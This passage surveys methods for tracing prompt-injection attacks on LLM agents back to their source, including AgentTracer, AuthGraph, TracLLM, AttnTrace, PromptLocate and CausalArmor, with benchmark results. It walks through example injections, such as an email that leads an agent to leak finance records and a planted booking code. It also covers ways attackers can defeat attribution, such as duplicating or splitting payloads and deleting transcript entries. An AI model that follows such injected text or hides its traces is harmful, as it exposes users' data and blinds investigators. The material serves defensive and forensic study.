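AgentTracer, from Yao and colleagues, located the most injection points in the comparison described earlier. It uses two kinds of evidence that BackTracker didn't have: the reasoning that many agents write down before each call, and the user's request, which gives an idea of what the agent should have been doing. AgentTracer starts from the anomalous action and works in four steps.

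1. Select the log segment. AgentTracer searches the log for calls that match the anomalous action's operation and target, starting with the most recent. For each match, it takes the part of the log between that call and the user request before it. If the later steps find an attack there, it stops. Otherwise it tries the next match.

2. Build the graph. The user's request is one node, and each email, page, file or other object that a successful call brought in or created is another. A model reads each reasoning record and extracts the objects that the agent based its decision on, the operation it planned, and the objects it expected to get. AgentTracer matches this to a call that succeeded, then draws an arrow from each object the decision was based on to each object the call produced. It ignores failed calls.

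3. Compare each call with what the user authorised. AgentTracer checks the action, the target and any constraints, and marks the arrow as misaligned if the call doesn't fit any part of the user's task.

4. Follow the misaligned arrows back. The walk starts at the object the anomalous action produced and ends when no earlier misaligned arrow remains. If the object at the end came from outside, AgentTracer reports it as the injection source and the log line where it entered as the injection point. The calls along the path form the attack chain. If the path ends anywhere else, AgentTracer doesn't report an injection.

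The comparison in step 3 is difficult because people leave most of a task unsaid. Yao and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a payroll spreadsheet if the total exceeds $1 million, and to send only the summary to an outside auditor. The agent must find and open the file, though the user mentions neither step. AgentTracer therefore has a knowledge base that lists what may reasonably come before and after each of 11 broad types of operation. Finding and reading the spreadsheet would pass. Deleting it would fail on the action, sending the summary to somebody else would fail on the target, and sending the summary when the total was only $900,000 would fail on a constraint.

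When the user tells the agent to follow a document, such as a setup manual, AgentTracer doesn't extend that authority to other sources. If the manual mentions a spreadsheet, the spreadsheet can supply data but can't add steps to the task.

### AgentTracer on the six-step log

Suppose the agent in the invented log had also recorded its reasoning, and had written at step 3 that the audit notice in E2 required copies of the finance records. The graph would then contain these links.

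| Step | Basis given in the reasoning | Object the call produced | Does it fit the user's request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user's request | E1 | Yes |
| 2 | The user's request | E2 | Yes |
| 3 | E2 | A list of files | No, wrong target |
| 4 | The list of files | F1 | No, wrong target |
| 5 | E1 | A calendar reminder | Yes |
| 6 | F1 and E2 | The outgoing email | No, wrong action |

The walk starts at the outgoing email and goes back through F1 and the list of files to E2. It stops there because the arrow into E2 isn't misaligned, as the user had asked the agent to read emails like E2. E2 came from outside, so AgentTracer would report it as the injection source, step 2 as the injection point, and steps 3, 4 and 6 as the attack chain.

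F1 is not blamed, even though its contents leaked, because a misaligned call brought it into the context, so the walk continues past it. Step 5 is also excluded because it fits the request and isn't on the path.

This result depends heavily on what the agent wrote. If the agent had explained step 3 by saying it needed bank details for the invoice in E1, one branch of the trail would end at a genuine supplier's email. If the agent had written throughout that the user wanted copies sent to the auditors, the trail would end at the user's request, and AgentTracer wouldn't report an injection.

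### What the arrows mean in different graphs

Two other systems in the comparison, AgentArmor and Agent-BOM, draw their graphs differently. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes AgentArmor as turning an agent's log into a program dependence graph. Such a graph shows which lines of a program use a value from another line, or run only because of a decision made there. AgentArmor adds security labels, much like those in the previous section, and checks whether they conflict.

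*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents Agent-BOM, a graph named after the bill of materials, which lists a product's parts. The graph contains the agent's lasting parts, such as its tools and long-term memory, as well as the events of a particular run. Each arrow has a named type. For example, an action can "invoke" a tool or "write to" memory, and one agent can "delegate to" another. The memory links help investigators trace attacks that span several sessions, such as the one that began with Monday's invoice and ended with Tuesday's payment. Investigators can also follow the arrows forward from E2 to see what else it affected, which might reveal a poisoned memory that hasn't done any harm yet.

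| System | What an arrow from A to B means | Basis for drawing it |
|---|---|---|
| BackTracker | A could have affected B | A system call in the log |
| ARGUS | A was in the model's input when it chose call B | The recorded input |
| AgentTracer | The agent gave A as a reason for the call that produced B | A model's reading of the agent's reasoning, matched to a successful call |
| AgentArmor | B relies on A, as one line of a program relies on another | A model's reading of the log |
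| Agent-BOM | A named relation, such as "invokes" or "writes to" | Events collected from the running agent |

In their survey of agent tracing, Wang and colleagues recommend treating how each link was produced as a separate property. This matters a lot to an investigator because links that come directly from recorded inputs are reliable but too numerous to be much use, while a model can select a more useful set but will get some links wrong.

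### Testing AgentTracer on 600 attacks

Yao and colleagues ran attacks from two benchmarks, AgentDyn and InjecAgent, and kept the logs of the successful ones. They randomly chose 300 logs from each benchmark and mixed them into the five months of ordinary records described earlier, which contain 9,000 background tool calls. They then gave AgentTracer the anomalous action and tested whether it could find the rest of the attack.

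| Measure | AgentDyn | InjecAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected | 98.67% | 96.00% |
| Injection points located | 93.33% | 95.00% |
| Path coverage | 89.24% | 91.25% |
| Path precision | 91.11% | 96.00% |

Across both benchmarks, AgentTracer located 565 of the 600 injection points (94.17%). Path coverage is the share of the real attack chain that a tool recovers, and path precision is the share of the calls it returns that belong to that chain. In the invented log, a tool that returned steps 3, 4, 5 and 6 would have 100% coverage but 75% precision, because step 5 isn't part of the chain.

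Most of the errors came from the graph. The model that reads the reasoning sometimes extracted the wrong object or operation, and sometimes the agent had used two names for the same thing. The agent's ordinary mistakes also added misaligned branches unrelated to the attack.

The 9,000 background calls were probably less of an obstacle than they sound. In another test on 100 different attacks, Yao and colleagues had a model search the entire history instead of using AgentTracer's method for narrowing it down. The model located 89% of the injection points, compared with 91% for the full system, but took 31% longer and used 51% more tokens.

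Two other changes reduced performance much more. AgentTracer located 74% when the graph linked each call only to the next one in time, and 64% when a model judged directly whether each call had strayed from the request, without the structured list of what the user had authorised. Working out what the user authorised seems to matter at least as much as drawing the right graph.

### Detecting an attack is easier than locating it

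The earlier comparison of eight methods on 100 attacks also measured how well each one recovered the attack chain.

| Method | Detected | Located | Path coverage | Path precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTracer | 98% | 94% | 88% | 93% |
| AgentArmor | 99% | 76% | 94% | 54% |
| Codex, reading the logs | 93% | 70% | 46% | 51% |
| ARGUS | 95% | 70% | 80% | 67% |
| OpenClaw, reading the logs | 89% | 69% | 45% | 50% |
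| AuthGraph | 100% | 68% | 88% | 75% |
| Agent-BOM | 52% | 43% | 51% | 46% |
| NeuroTaint | 98% | 40% | 48% | 91% |

The detection scores are less informative than they appear, because all 100 logs contained a successful attack and a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. Guessing would rarely locate an injection, though, since a method has to pick the right line out of the whole log.

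NeuroTaint has the largest gap between detecting attacks and locating them. Nearly all the calls it returned belonged to the attack, but it missed about half of the attack chain.

AgentArmor has the opposite weakness. It recovered more of the attack chain than any other method, but nearly half of the calls it returned were not part of the attack. Its results might suit a company that wants to find all the damage and has people to check them, but they would be a poor basis for automatically reversing every call it returned.

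### What these results leave open

AgentTracer can start only after someone has found the anomalous action. For example, if a company discovers its finance records on a public website, it first has to work out which tool call sent them there. AgentTracer can search for a call that matches a description, but the company needs to know roughly what kind of call to look for.

The test also doesn't show how often AgentTracer would mistake an agent's error for an attack. In the 100 injection-free logs described earlier, AgentTracer wrongly marked 13 of 369 legitimate links (3.5%) as misaligned, but Yao and colleagues didn't run the backward walk on those logs. Requiring the trail to end at outside content would prevent many false alarms, but not all. Suppose an agent misreads a genuine supplier's email and sends a file to the wrong person. The call is misaligned and the trail ends at an outside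 email, so AgentTracer would report an injection even though the email contains no instruction. An investigator should therefore always read the reported item.

The comparison with the other methods is less certain, partly because the team had to rebuild some of them. ARGUS and AuthGraph are also designed to stop attacks rather than trace them afterwards. Agent-BOM scored low, whereas Li and colleagues report that it accurately reconstructed the attacks in their four test scenarios. Four scenarios are too few to prove much, but the difference might also come from how Yao and colleagues set up Agent-BOM.

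Every method that needed a language model used deepseek-v4-flash. This makes the comparison fairer, but it may understate what a general agent could do. Codex, without any special preparation, tied for third at locating injection points. It might get much closer to AgentTracer with one of the strongest current models.

AgentTracer also needs the agent's reasoning, which some logs don't include. Yao and colleagues suggest that the 74% result from the graph that linked calls in time order gives some idea of how much accuracy would fall without the reasoning. They also acknowledge that the reasoning, even when logged, may not reflect why the model acted.

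It can also miss injected content because the log segment it selects starts at the last user request before the anomalous action. If the agent read E2 while answering an earlier question, E2 could still be in the context but outside the segment. Yao and colleagues describe a way to follow instructions that pass through stored memory into a later session. It located more than 85% of the injection points in 45 cases, a sample they consider too small for a general conclusion.

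### When the payload misleads the graph builder

AgentTracer, AgentArmor and a Codex agent reading logs all rely on a model to interpret text that may contain the payload. Wang, Li and Tian, who developed AuthGraph, object to AgentArmor on these grounds. An attacker's text could cause the model that builds the graph to record the wrong source for a value, and nothing in the graph would reveal the error.

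AuthGraph deals with this by building two graphs. The first describes what the agent did, and the model that builds it receives everything, including the payload. Another model builds the second graph from only the user's request and the list of available tools, so the attacker's text can't affect that graph. AuthGraph then looks for differences between the two.

In the AuthGraph example, a user asks an agent to book a flight and a hotel for a conference. A hotel listing contains a planted instruction to use the flight code EVIL-123. The clean graph includes a rule that the flight code must come from the flight search. AuthGraph looks for EVIL-123 in the original text of the flight results, doesn't find it, and flags the booking. This check would work even if the first graph wrongly showed the code as coming from the flight search.

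The clean graph helps more with detecting an attack than with tracing its source. It can show that EVIL-123 didn't come from the flight search, but not that it came from the hotel listing. To learn that, an investigator has to rely on the first graph or search every tool result for the code. The search would work for something as distinctive as EVIL-123, but not for an idea the agent had paraphrased. This may partly explain why AuthGraph detected every attack in the comparison but located only 68% of the injection points.

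AuthGraph's design also doesn't cover an attacker who plants the false code in the flight results themselves, since that is where the code should come from.

AgentTracer has some built-in protection, since each link has to match a call that succeeded. A payload therefore can't add a call that never happened, but it could still lead the agent to give a false reason for a real one. Yao and colleagues report no experiments with payloads written to deceive the tracer. The closest tests used attacks written with knowledge of ARGUS, but they measured whether ARGUS would block an action, not whether it would find the source.

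An investigator who gives a log to a general agent should assume that the injected instructions in it could still work on that agent. A sensible precaution is to give the agent a copy of the log, withhold tools for sending messages or changing files, and then check its answer against the original item.

### Origin and the code that admitted the content

In many applications built around a language model, the developer's code determines what happens next, and the log may contain little detail about individual steps. For these applications, Cai and colleagues, who described the GPT-Researcher case, built Origin, a tool that searches the source code for the function call that first let the malicious content in.

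The GPT-Researcher case shows why such a tool is needed. The log had narrowed the cause to the user's collection of reference documents, but it contained no function calls. An automatic analysis of the source code found 1,895 calls that could have brought in untrusted content. The analyst used log messages to rule out parts of the code, but 1,518 calls remained.

The correct candidate was a call to a function named "load" on an object named "loader". Neither name shows a connection to reference documents, so the analyst had to find where the code created the object and read the surrounding functions to learn what the call did. Cai and colleagues estimate that repeating this for every candidate would take hours.

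Origin reduces this work by grouping the application's functions according to what they do, such as receiving input, recalling stored information, assembling prompts, or planning and acting. Developers first have to label the functions that deal directly with outside or stored information, which made up 2.4% to 8.9% of all functions in the five applications tested.

The analyst can then ask whether data could flow from stored information into a prompt, and from a prompt into an action. In the GPT-Researcher case, filtering the graph this way reduced it from 7,284 nodes to 2,213. The analyst inspected the relevant functions in the smaller graph, chose a likely start and end point, and asked for the paths between them. Those paths led to the right call.

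Cai and colleagues investigated eight incidents in five applications this way, and each time the analyst ended up with a single candidate, which was correct. One incident involved Quivr, an assistant that stores its conversations. It had stored an attacker's chat message and later retrieved it while talking to someone else. The analyst had to trace how the message was written and how it was read separately, then noticed that both paths used the same database table.

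These results are encouraging, but they come from the researchers' own case studies. Their user study had four participants and covered only the labelling of functions, so it is unclear how easily an outside analyst would choose the right start and end points.

Origin also gives a narrower result than AgentTracer does. It finds a line of code, and every reference document may pass through that line. If the application logged which file it was loading, the user can find the poisoned one and delete it. If not, the developers can only add a log message there to help trace future incidents.

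Origin isn't designed for agents like the one in the invented log, where the model chooses each next step, because the source code doesn't reveal which tool the model will pick. The coding agent SWE-agent was a partial exception. Its model also chooses each step in a loop, but in the incident Cai and colleagues studied, the malicious GitHub issue entered before the loop began and the harm came after it ended, so Origin could follow the data through the loop without knowing what the model chose at each pass.

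### Code that the agent launched

If the agent runs a script that changes files and contacts a server, AgentTracer records only the call that started the script. Yao and colleagues suggest also recording system calls, file access and network activity, and linking these records to the tool call that launched the code. AgentSight is one system-level tracing tool made for agents.

The attack on Cline shows how the two kinds of graph could be used together. If both had existed, an investigator could have used the operating system's records to trace back from the attacker's server to the package's install script, and from there to the install command. The next step back would have been the agent's own process, where the investigator would have run into dependency explosion because that process had also handled everything else the agent read. A graph of the agent's decisions could then have linked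 the install command to the issue title.

All of these methods assume that nobody has altered the log. BackTracker had some protection against this, because King and Chen ran the monitored system inside a virtual machine and recorded its activity from outside. Yao and colleagues assume that the attacker can't change the records, as do Li and colleagues. In their survey, Wang and colleagues found that few systems report any way of detecting such changes.

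The risk is greater for a coding agent that can edit files on the machine where its transcript is stored. An attacker could instruct the agent to delete the part of the transcript that contains the payload, and the backward walk would then end too early or at the wrong item. A company can guard against this by copying each record to a separate machine as the agent works.

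## Testing which text caused the action

A graph of an agent's decisions depends largely on the reasons the agent wrote down, which may not be the real ones. An investigator who can still run the model can test the cause more directly with counterfactual replay, which means removing E2 from the context, keeping everything else the same, and running the model again to see whether it still sends the outside email.

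### Removing one item at a time

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a single replay proves little. The investigator has to repeat each test and compare rates. An item's leave-one-out score is the fall in the action's probability when that item is missing:

score(item) = P(action | full context) − P(action | context without the item)

Suppose the investigator of the invented log rebuilds the context as it stood just before step 6, disconnects the mail tool, and asks the model for its next call 20 times. The investigator counts the runs in which the model tries to send any email to the outside "audit" address, then repeats the test without E1, without E2, and without F1. The resulting rates are invented too.

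| Context | Outside emails in 20 replays | Rate | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything present | 19 | 0.95 | |
| Without E1 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Without E2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Without F1 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

The count of 19 emails shows that the logged action is repeatable, and the other rows would mean little without it. Removing E1 lowered the count to 18, which is probably chance. If the true rate had stayed at 95%, the model would still have sent 18 or fewer emails about a quarter of the time.

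With E2 removed, the model sent no emails in 20 replays. This is strong evidence that E2 caused the emails, but it doesn't show that the model would never send the email without E2. Even if the true rate were as high as 14%, 20 replays would produce no emails about one time in twenty.

Without F1 the agent had no finance records to send, but it still wrote to the outside address in 14 replays, perhaps with the list of files from step 3. The drop from 19 to 14 might be real, but 20 replays are too few to be sure.

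F1's score depends on how the investigator defines the action. If the action were "an email containing the finance records", the rate without F1 would be zero and F1 would score as high as E2. Defining the action by its recipient instead of its contents separates the source of the instruction from the source of the data. The investigator can also put E2 back without the sentence about audit copies. If the rate stays at zero, the payload is in that sentence.

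Deleting an item can itself change the model's behavior, because the log would show the agent opening E2 and getting nothing back. Replacing E2 with a dull email of similar length avoids this.

### When two emails carry the same payload

Suppose the attacker also sent E3, with the same sentence about audit copies. If the investigator removes either E2 or E3, the agent follows the other, and the rate stays at 19 in 20. Both emails therefore score zero and appear not to have caused the action.

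Experiments show the same failure. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) planted the same malicious instruction five times in long documents and used several methods to identify the five passages most responsible for the model's answer. On one set of documents, only 17% of the passages leave-one-out selected were malicious. EchoLeak's email repeated its instructions under many headings, so an investigator who tested its passages one by one could have cleared them all. Removing the whole email would have avoided this problem, unless the attacker had sent several.

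Shapley values, which come from the theory of how to divide a group's winnings fairly, deal with duplicates better. They average an item's effect over every combination of the other items:

φ(i) = Σ [ |R|! (n − |R| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(R with i) − v(R) ]

Here n is the number of items, the sum runs over every set R that leaves out item i, and v(R) is the probability of the action when only the items in R are present. To keep the sum short, suppose the agent always sends the outside email if it has read E2 or E3, and never otherwise. For E2, we need to consider two sets.

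- R is empty. The weight is 0! × 1! / 2! = 1/2, and adding E2 raises the probability from 0 to 1. This contributes 1/2.
- R contains E3. The weight is 1! × 0! / 2! = 1/2, but the probability is already 1, so adding E2 contributes nothing.

The total is 1/2, and by the same sum E3 also gets 1/2. With five copies, each would get 1/5.

However, two texts would also get 1/2 each if each contained half of an instruction and the agent needed both halves. The investigator has to look at the simpler tests to tell these cases apart.

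| Test | Two copies, either enough | Two halves, both needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rate with only that text present | 1 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out score | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Shapley values can also assign the most blame to an innocent item. Suppose leaking the finance records requires F1 and at least one of the two emails. If the three items arrive in random order, F1 completes the required set in four of the six possible orders. E2 completes it only in the order F1, E2, E3, and E3 only in the order F1, E3, E2. So F1 gets 2/3 and each malicious email gets 1/6. These scores correctly reflect that the leak depended more on F1 than on either email, but an investigator who read them as a ranking of suspects would start with the company's own file.

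### Searching a long context

Exact Shapley values take too much computation for most real contexts, since 50 items have more than a quadrillion combinations. The usual shortcut is to add the items in a few random orders and average the results.

TracLLM reduces the work further by searching in groups. Suppose a context has 200 passages and the investigator wants the five that mattered most. TracLLM halves the context repeatedly until it has more than five groups, in this case eight groups of 25. It scores each group, keeps the best five, splits each of those in half, and repeats until five single passages remain. It runs this search three times, once scoring each group by its effect on its own, once by leave-one-out, and once by a version of the Shapley value that averages only the largest fifth of the group's effects. It then takes each passage's highest score from the three searches and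 returns the five passages that score highest. Averaging only the largest effects helps with a passage that matters only in combination with another, because the many random orders in which that passage adds nothing would lower a full average.

TracLLM needs the probability that the model would produce the original output again. Anyone can calculate this for an open-weight model, but many commercial services don't reveal it. For those, TracLLM can instead measure how closely each new output matches the wording of the original.

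*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster method from the same laboratory. As a language model writes, it gives every earlier token an attention weight, which determines how much that token contributes to the next step of the calculation. AttnTrace scores a passage by averaging its five highest weights, since most of the others are noise. Attention also spreads out when several passages push toward the same output, so AttnTrace repeats the measurement 30 times, each time on a random 40% of the passages, so that those passages appear together less often.

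AttnTrace needs access to the model's internal weights. If the model is closed, AttnTrace feeds the context and the output to an open model and reads that model's attention instead.

Both papers tested mainly question answering and summarising, with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. The table gives results for two of their six datasets. MuSiQue has questions about long documents, which contained five copies of a malicious instruction. For HotpotQA, the model received 50 passages retrieved from a database in which the researchers had planted five false passages per question. Times are per answer, on A100 graphics processors.

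| Method | MuSiQue: precision, recall | Time | HotpotQA: precision, recall | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17, 0.13 | 192 s | 0.27, 0.27 | 27 s |
| Each passage alone | 0.94, 0.77 | 4 s | 0.77, 0.77 | 2 s |
| Shapley, few random orders | 0.68, 0.55 | 456 s | 0.75, 0.75 | 146 s |
| TracLLM | 0.94, 0.77 | 404 s | 0.80, 0.80 | 135 s |
| AttnTrace | 0.99, 0.81 | 22 s | 0.95, 0.95 | 8 s |

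Recall on MuSiQue is lower partly because some instructions spanned two passages. Each document therefore had about six malicious passages, but each method could name only five.

Showing the model one passage at a time did as well as TracLLM on MuSiQue with a hundredth of the computation, so it is a sensible first test. But it works only when a single passage is enough to produce the output. When Wang, Zou and colleagues split an instruction between two passages, this test found 14% of the malicious passages, while TracLLM found 95%. AttnTrace found 98% in a similar test.

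These methods always return a fixed number of passages, so most of the passages they return may be harmless. With one planted instruction per document, TracLLM found 93% of the malicious passages, but only 24% of the passages it returned were malicious. An investigator can check the list by removing the returned passages and running the model again. In one MuSiQue test with three planted instructions, removing them reduced the attack's success rate from 77% to 3%.

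This check matters more for AttnTrace because attention shows which text the model drew on, not whether the output would have been different without that text. With a stand-in model, it doesn't show which text the original model drew on. The method still seems to find the right passages. With Llama 3.1 8B standing in for GPT-5, AttnTrace found 92% of the malicious passages in MuSiQue documents, and removing the passages it identified reduced the attack's success rate from 60% to zero.

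In a more realistic case, GPT-4o-mini recommended accepting an 18,350-word research paper that contained a hidden instruction to give it a positive review. AttnTrace examined the paper and ranked the passage with the instruction first, in 36 seconds.

There is much less evidence from agents. Both papers tested EHRAgent, a healthcare agent, with 50 stored memories in its context, three of them malicious. TracLLM found between 98% and 100% of the malicious memories across five versions of the attack. In one version, removing the memories it identified reduced the attack's success rate from 93% to zero. AttnTrace also did well. But an agent that consults one set of memories is simpler than one that has read emails, searched files and written notes to itself over dozens of calls.

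### Finding the payload without testing its effect

PromptLocate (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes an item that someone already believes contains an injection and searches it for the words that make up the payload. It doesn't use the agent's action.

1. It cuts the text into short segments, starting a new one wherever two neighbouring words have sufficiently different meanings.
2. A detector, which is a language model trained to recognise injected instructions, reads the text from the beginning. PromptLocate finds the shortest opening stretch that the detector flags, marks the last segment of that stretch as malicious, removes it and repeats the search until the detector flags nothing.
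3. An injection may also include material for the model to work on, which doesn't look like an instruction. PromptLocate looks for this in the text after each marked segment by testing whether it makes the rest of the item less predictable.

Reading segments together helps because the detector may not recognise an instruction that is split across them. In one test, the detector missed 63% of malicious segments when it saw them individually, but the full PromptLocate method still recovered nearly all of the injected text.

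PromptLocate needs no access to the model that the attacker targeted. On a benchmark of seven ordinary language tasks, its precision and recall, measured by word rather than by passage, were between 0.95 and 1.00. Jia and colleagues also tested it on agents, using GPT-4o on AgentDojo.

| AgentDojo tasks | Precision | Recall | Attack success before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 0.98 | 0.96 | 65% | 0% |
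| Travel | 0.86 | 0.94 | 54% | 6% |
| Slack | 0.97 | 0.73 | 92% | 5% |
| Workspace | 0.86 | 0.90 | 23% | 6% |

PromptLocate took about 11 seconds per item on the language tasks with a modest graphics processor, but these items were short. When Wang, Geng and colleagues ran it on the long MuSiQue documents, about 93% of the text it marked was clean. They suggest this is because its detector had not been trained on long texts.

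The two kinds of method can be combined. PromptLocate's detector was adapted from DataSentinel, which flagged every clean MuSiQue document as malicious. When DataSentinel was run only on three passages selected by AttnTrace, it flagged 6% of the clean documents but missed up to 21% of the real attacks, depending on the attack type. An investigator could likewise use replay or AttnTrace to identify the email and PromptLocate to find the sentence within it.

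PromptLocate may mark a passage that had no effect on the agent's action. If E1 contained a crude injection that the agent ignored, PromptLocate might well mark it, and might miss E2's statement about audit copies because it resembles ordinary business prose. The only way to show which passage affected the action is to change the context and observe whether the action changes.

### Scores calculated before the action

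Two defences run a counterfactual test while the agent runs. If a company stored the results, an investigator would have scores from the original run instead of from a reconstruction.

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, start from the idea that a legitimate action should depend more on the user's request than on anything the agent has read. Before a consequential call, such as sending a message, CausalArmor calculates a leave-one-out score for the request and for each tool result:

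Δ(X) = [ log P(call | context) − log P(call | context without X) ] / length of the call

If any tool result outscores the user's request by more than a set margin, CausalArmor has a model remove the instructions from that result, hides the reasoning the agent wrote after reading it, and lets the agent choose again. A company can adjust the margin to flag more or fewer results.

This reduced attack success on AgentDojo to almost zero. Kim and colleagues also used DoomArena, where an attacking model can read the conversation and adapt its injections. Attack success against an agent based on Gemini 3 Pro fell from 88.9% to 3.7%, while the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell only from 73.6% to 71.0%.

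For step 6, the request to summarise emails and set reminders would do little to raise the probability of sending an outside email, while E2 would raise it a lot, so CausalArmor should flag E2. But the score measures the probability of the exact call, including its text, and the model could hardly reproduce the finance records without F1, so F1 might well score higher than E2. That wouldn't matter much to a defence, which would interrupt the call either way, but it could lead an investigator to the wrong item.

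The scores also usually come from a smaller stand-in model, Gemma 3 12B in the main tests, so they describe what would have influenced that model. Because they are leave-one-out scores, two copies of a payload could both score low, since removing one leaves the other in place. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is "not a full structural causal model" and that an attacker could try to spread influence over several items, though they consider this hard to do in ordinary language.

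CausalArmor's scores also have a selection problem, much like the one with Microsoft's injection flag. If CausalArmor had worked, it would probably have prevented the harmful call, so the scores stored for a successful attack will mostly be ones that looked normal. An investigator shouldn't take them as evidence that nothing was wrong. A company that recorded the scores without acting on them would not have this problem.

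*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) rewords what the agent has read instead of removing it. Before each call, a model rewrites every tool result to keep its facts but weaken its instructions. Structured data becomes plain sentences, and "you should send the report" becomes "the text says someone should send the report". A stricter setting also removes claims that an action is necessary. AttriGuard then gives the agent the same history of calls with the rewritten results and asks for its next call again. If the agent no longer makes an equivalent call, AttriGuard blocks the original.

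For an investigator, rewriting an email has an advantage over deleting it because the rewritten version keeps information the agent may need. If the agent needed an address from a genuine email, deleting the email would prevent even a legitimate reply.

AttriGuard stopped every attack in the main AgentDojo tests, which used four standard attack types. Attackers who knew how AttriGuard worked and could try 200 times succeeded in 6.6% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9.8% against Llama 3.3 70B.

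A block at step 6 would suggest that something the agent had read was steering it, but wouldn't show which item, because AttriGuard weakens all of them at once. An investigator could adapt the method by weakening one item at a time, though the paper doesn't test this.

A block doesn't prove that there was an attack, either. With Llama 3.3 70B, AttriGuard reduced the completion of ordinary travel tasks by roughly 20%. Some of these tasks needed as many as 18 calls, and the model's choices varied enough between the two runs that AttriGuard flagged legitimate calls as injected. It also doesn't cover cases where the user tells the agent to do whatever a document says. The document should control the action in those cases, and a test of influence can't show whether the user wanted that.

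### Looking inside the model

Researchers use an attribution graph to try to show how a model arrived at an output. Its nodes are patterns of activity inside the model, which researchers can often match to a concept, and its arrows show the estimated contribution of each pattern to the next. For step 6, such a graph might connect the words about audit copies in E2 to the choice of the mail tool.

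Researchers usually build such a graph using a simplified copy of the model, so it is best treated as a hypothesis. They test it with another counterfactual experiment, suppressing a pattern inside the model and checking whether the output changes. This work requires the model's weights, so for most commercial agents only the company that made the model could do it.

### Repeating a run

Every replay assumes that the investigator can recreate the original conditions, and this is often the weakest part of the evidence.

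The first obstacle is randomness. He et al. chose settings that should make a model's output repeatable and fixed the random seeds, but results still varied between runs. They blame this mainly on providers sending requests to different versions of the model or different machines. The investigator should therefore report how many replays were run and how often the action occurred, even with settings meant to remove randomness.

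Real attacks may also succeed much less often than 19 times in 20, and the investigator sees only the cases where they worked. If an attack works 2% of the time, the investigator would need about 150 replays for a 95% chance of seeing the action even once. Twenty replays that produced no outside email would therefore be very weak evidence that E2 was harmless.

The model may no longer exist in the same form, because providers withdraw old versions and change the software around current ones. A newer model may refuse a payload that its predecessor followed. If the agent never sends the email even with all the original text present, the investigator has no action to explain and so can't calculate useful scores.

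A similar model can sometimes substitute for the agent's own model when computing leave-one-out scores. Kim and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues (2024), who found a correlation of 0.94 between scores from models that differed tenfold in size. In Kim and colleagues' own tests, substitutes with more than 12 billion parameters worked nearly as well as the agent's own model, while smaller ones let more attacks through. These results are good evidence that substitutes work on average, but they don't show that a substitute is right about a particular call.

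A replay shouldn't send another email or make another payment, and a live search might return different results from the ones the agent saw. Instead of running the tools again, the investigator can give the model the results stored in the log. If the agent makes a call that isn't in the log, the investigator has to stop the replay, invent a plausible result or use a safe copy of the tool, and should report which they chose.

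### Steps that depend on earlier steps

The 20 replays of step 6 kept steps 1 to 5 as they were in the log. If the agent had started again from the beginning each time, small, innocent differences would have accumulated and made the replays harder to compare. AttriGuard (He et al.) fixes the earlier calls for the same reason.

But keeping the earlier steps also hides some of E2's effect. The agent searched for bank details and opened F1 because of E2, and both calls stay in the context after the investigator removes E2, along with any reasoning the agent wrote. If the agent noted at step 3 that finance wanted copies sent to the audit address, that note could lead it to send the email even without E2. E2 would then get a low score for an action it had caused.

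CausalArmor's results suggest that this does happen. When it cleaned the malicious item but left the agent's later reasoning in place, attacks succeeded 1.75% of the time, compared with 0.29% when it also hid the reasoning. The difference is small, but the agent's reasoning evidently still contained the instruction.

An investigator can deal with this by testing each suspicious call separately. The first test would stop the log after step 2 and compare how often the agent searches for bank details with and without E2. The next would do the same for opening F1. A full rerun from step 2, with the later reasoning removed, would then measure E2's total effect. If the replay of step 6 and the full rerun give different results, the agent's notes are a likely reason, and they are worth reading anyway. Reconstructing the whole attack chain still requires the kind of graph described earlier, but these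 tests can check its individual links.

### Payloads written to mislead attribution

Attackers can make attribution harder by duplicating a payload or splitting it into pieces. Wang, Geng and colleagues scattered four pieces of an instruction through each document. AttnTrace found 77% to 87% of the malicious passages when it could flag five passages, and 88% to 98% when it could flag ten, but more than half of the ten were not malicious. The attack mostly failed until the researchers removed the user's own instruction.

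AttnTrace was also tested against payloads designed to control the output without attracting attention. The strongest version succeeded 98% of the time, and AttnTrace still identified the right passage in every successful case. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one kind of attack on a small model, with a single malicious passage in each context.

Asking a model to name its sources is much easier to defeat. On one set of questions, GPT-4o correctly cited 88% of the planted passages. After Wang, Zou and colleagues added a sentence to each passage asking the model not to cite it, the figure fell to 50%.

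An attacker could also make an innocent item look responsible. If E2's statement about audit copies applied only when a certain supplier's invoice was present, removing that supplier's genuine email, E1, would stop the action just as removing E2 would. Both would then score 0.95. The investigator could tell them apart by replacing E1 with a different invoice from the same supplier, though reading the two emails would probably be faster. If the action came back after the replacement, E1's particular wording had not caused it.

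### What could cause the action and what did

A replay shows what a text can do to a model under certain conditions, but it cannot exactly reproduce the original incident, which may have involved a different version of the model. To argue that E2 caused the email at step 6, the investigator also needs evidence that E2 was in the context at the time, that the replay conditions were close to the original ones, and that no other item could have produced the same action.

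Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they ask whether an exposure caused one patient's illness. They compare the illness rate among exposed people, p₁, with the rate among unexposed people, p₀. If the two groups are otherwise alike, at least (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ of the cases among exposed people would not have occurred without the exposure.

For E2, p₁ is 0.95 and the observed p₀ is 0. Using the cautious figure of 0.14 for p₀ gives (0.95 − 0.14) / 0.95, or about 85%. So if the replays were faithful, at least 85% of the runs that sent the outside email would not have done so without E2. For F1, the same calculation gives 0.25 / 0.95, or about 26%, before allowing for chance.

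This calculation is especially useful for attacks that rarely work. Suppose the agent sends the outside email in 2% of runs with E2 and 0.1% without it. The leave-one-out score is only 0.019, but at least 95% of the emails sent in runs with E2 would not have been sent without it. The investigator would need thousands of replays to measure rates that low, which may be practical for a single model call but not for a long run with many tools.

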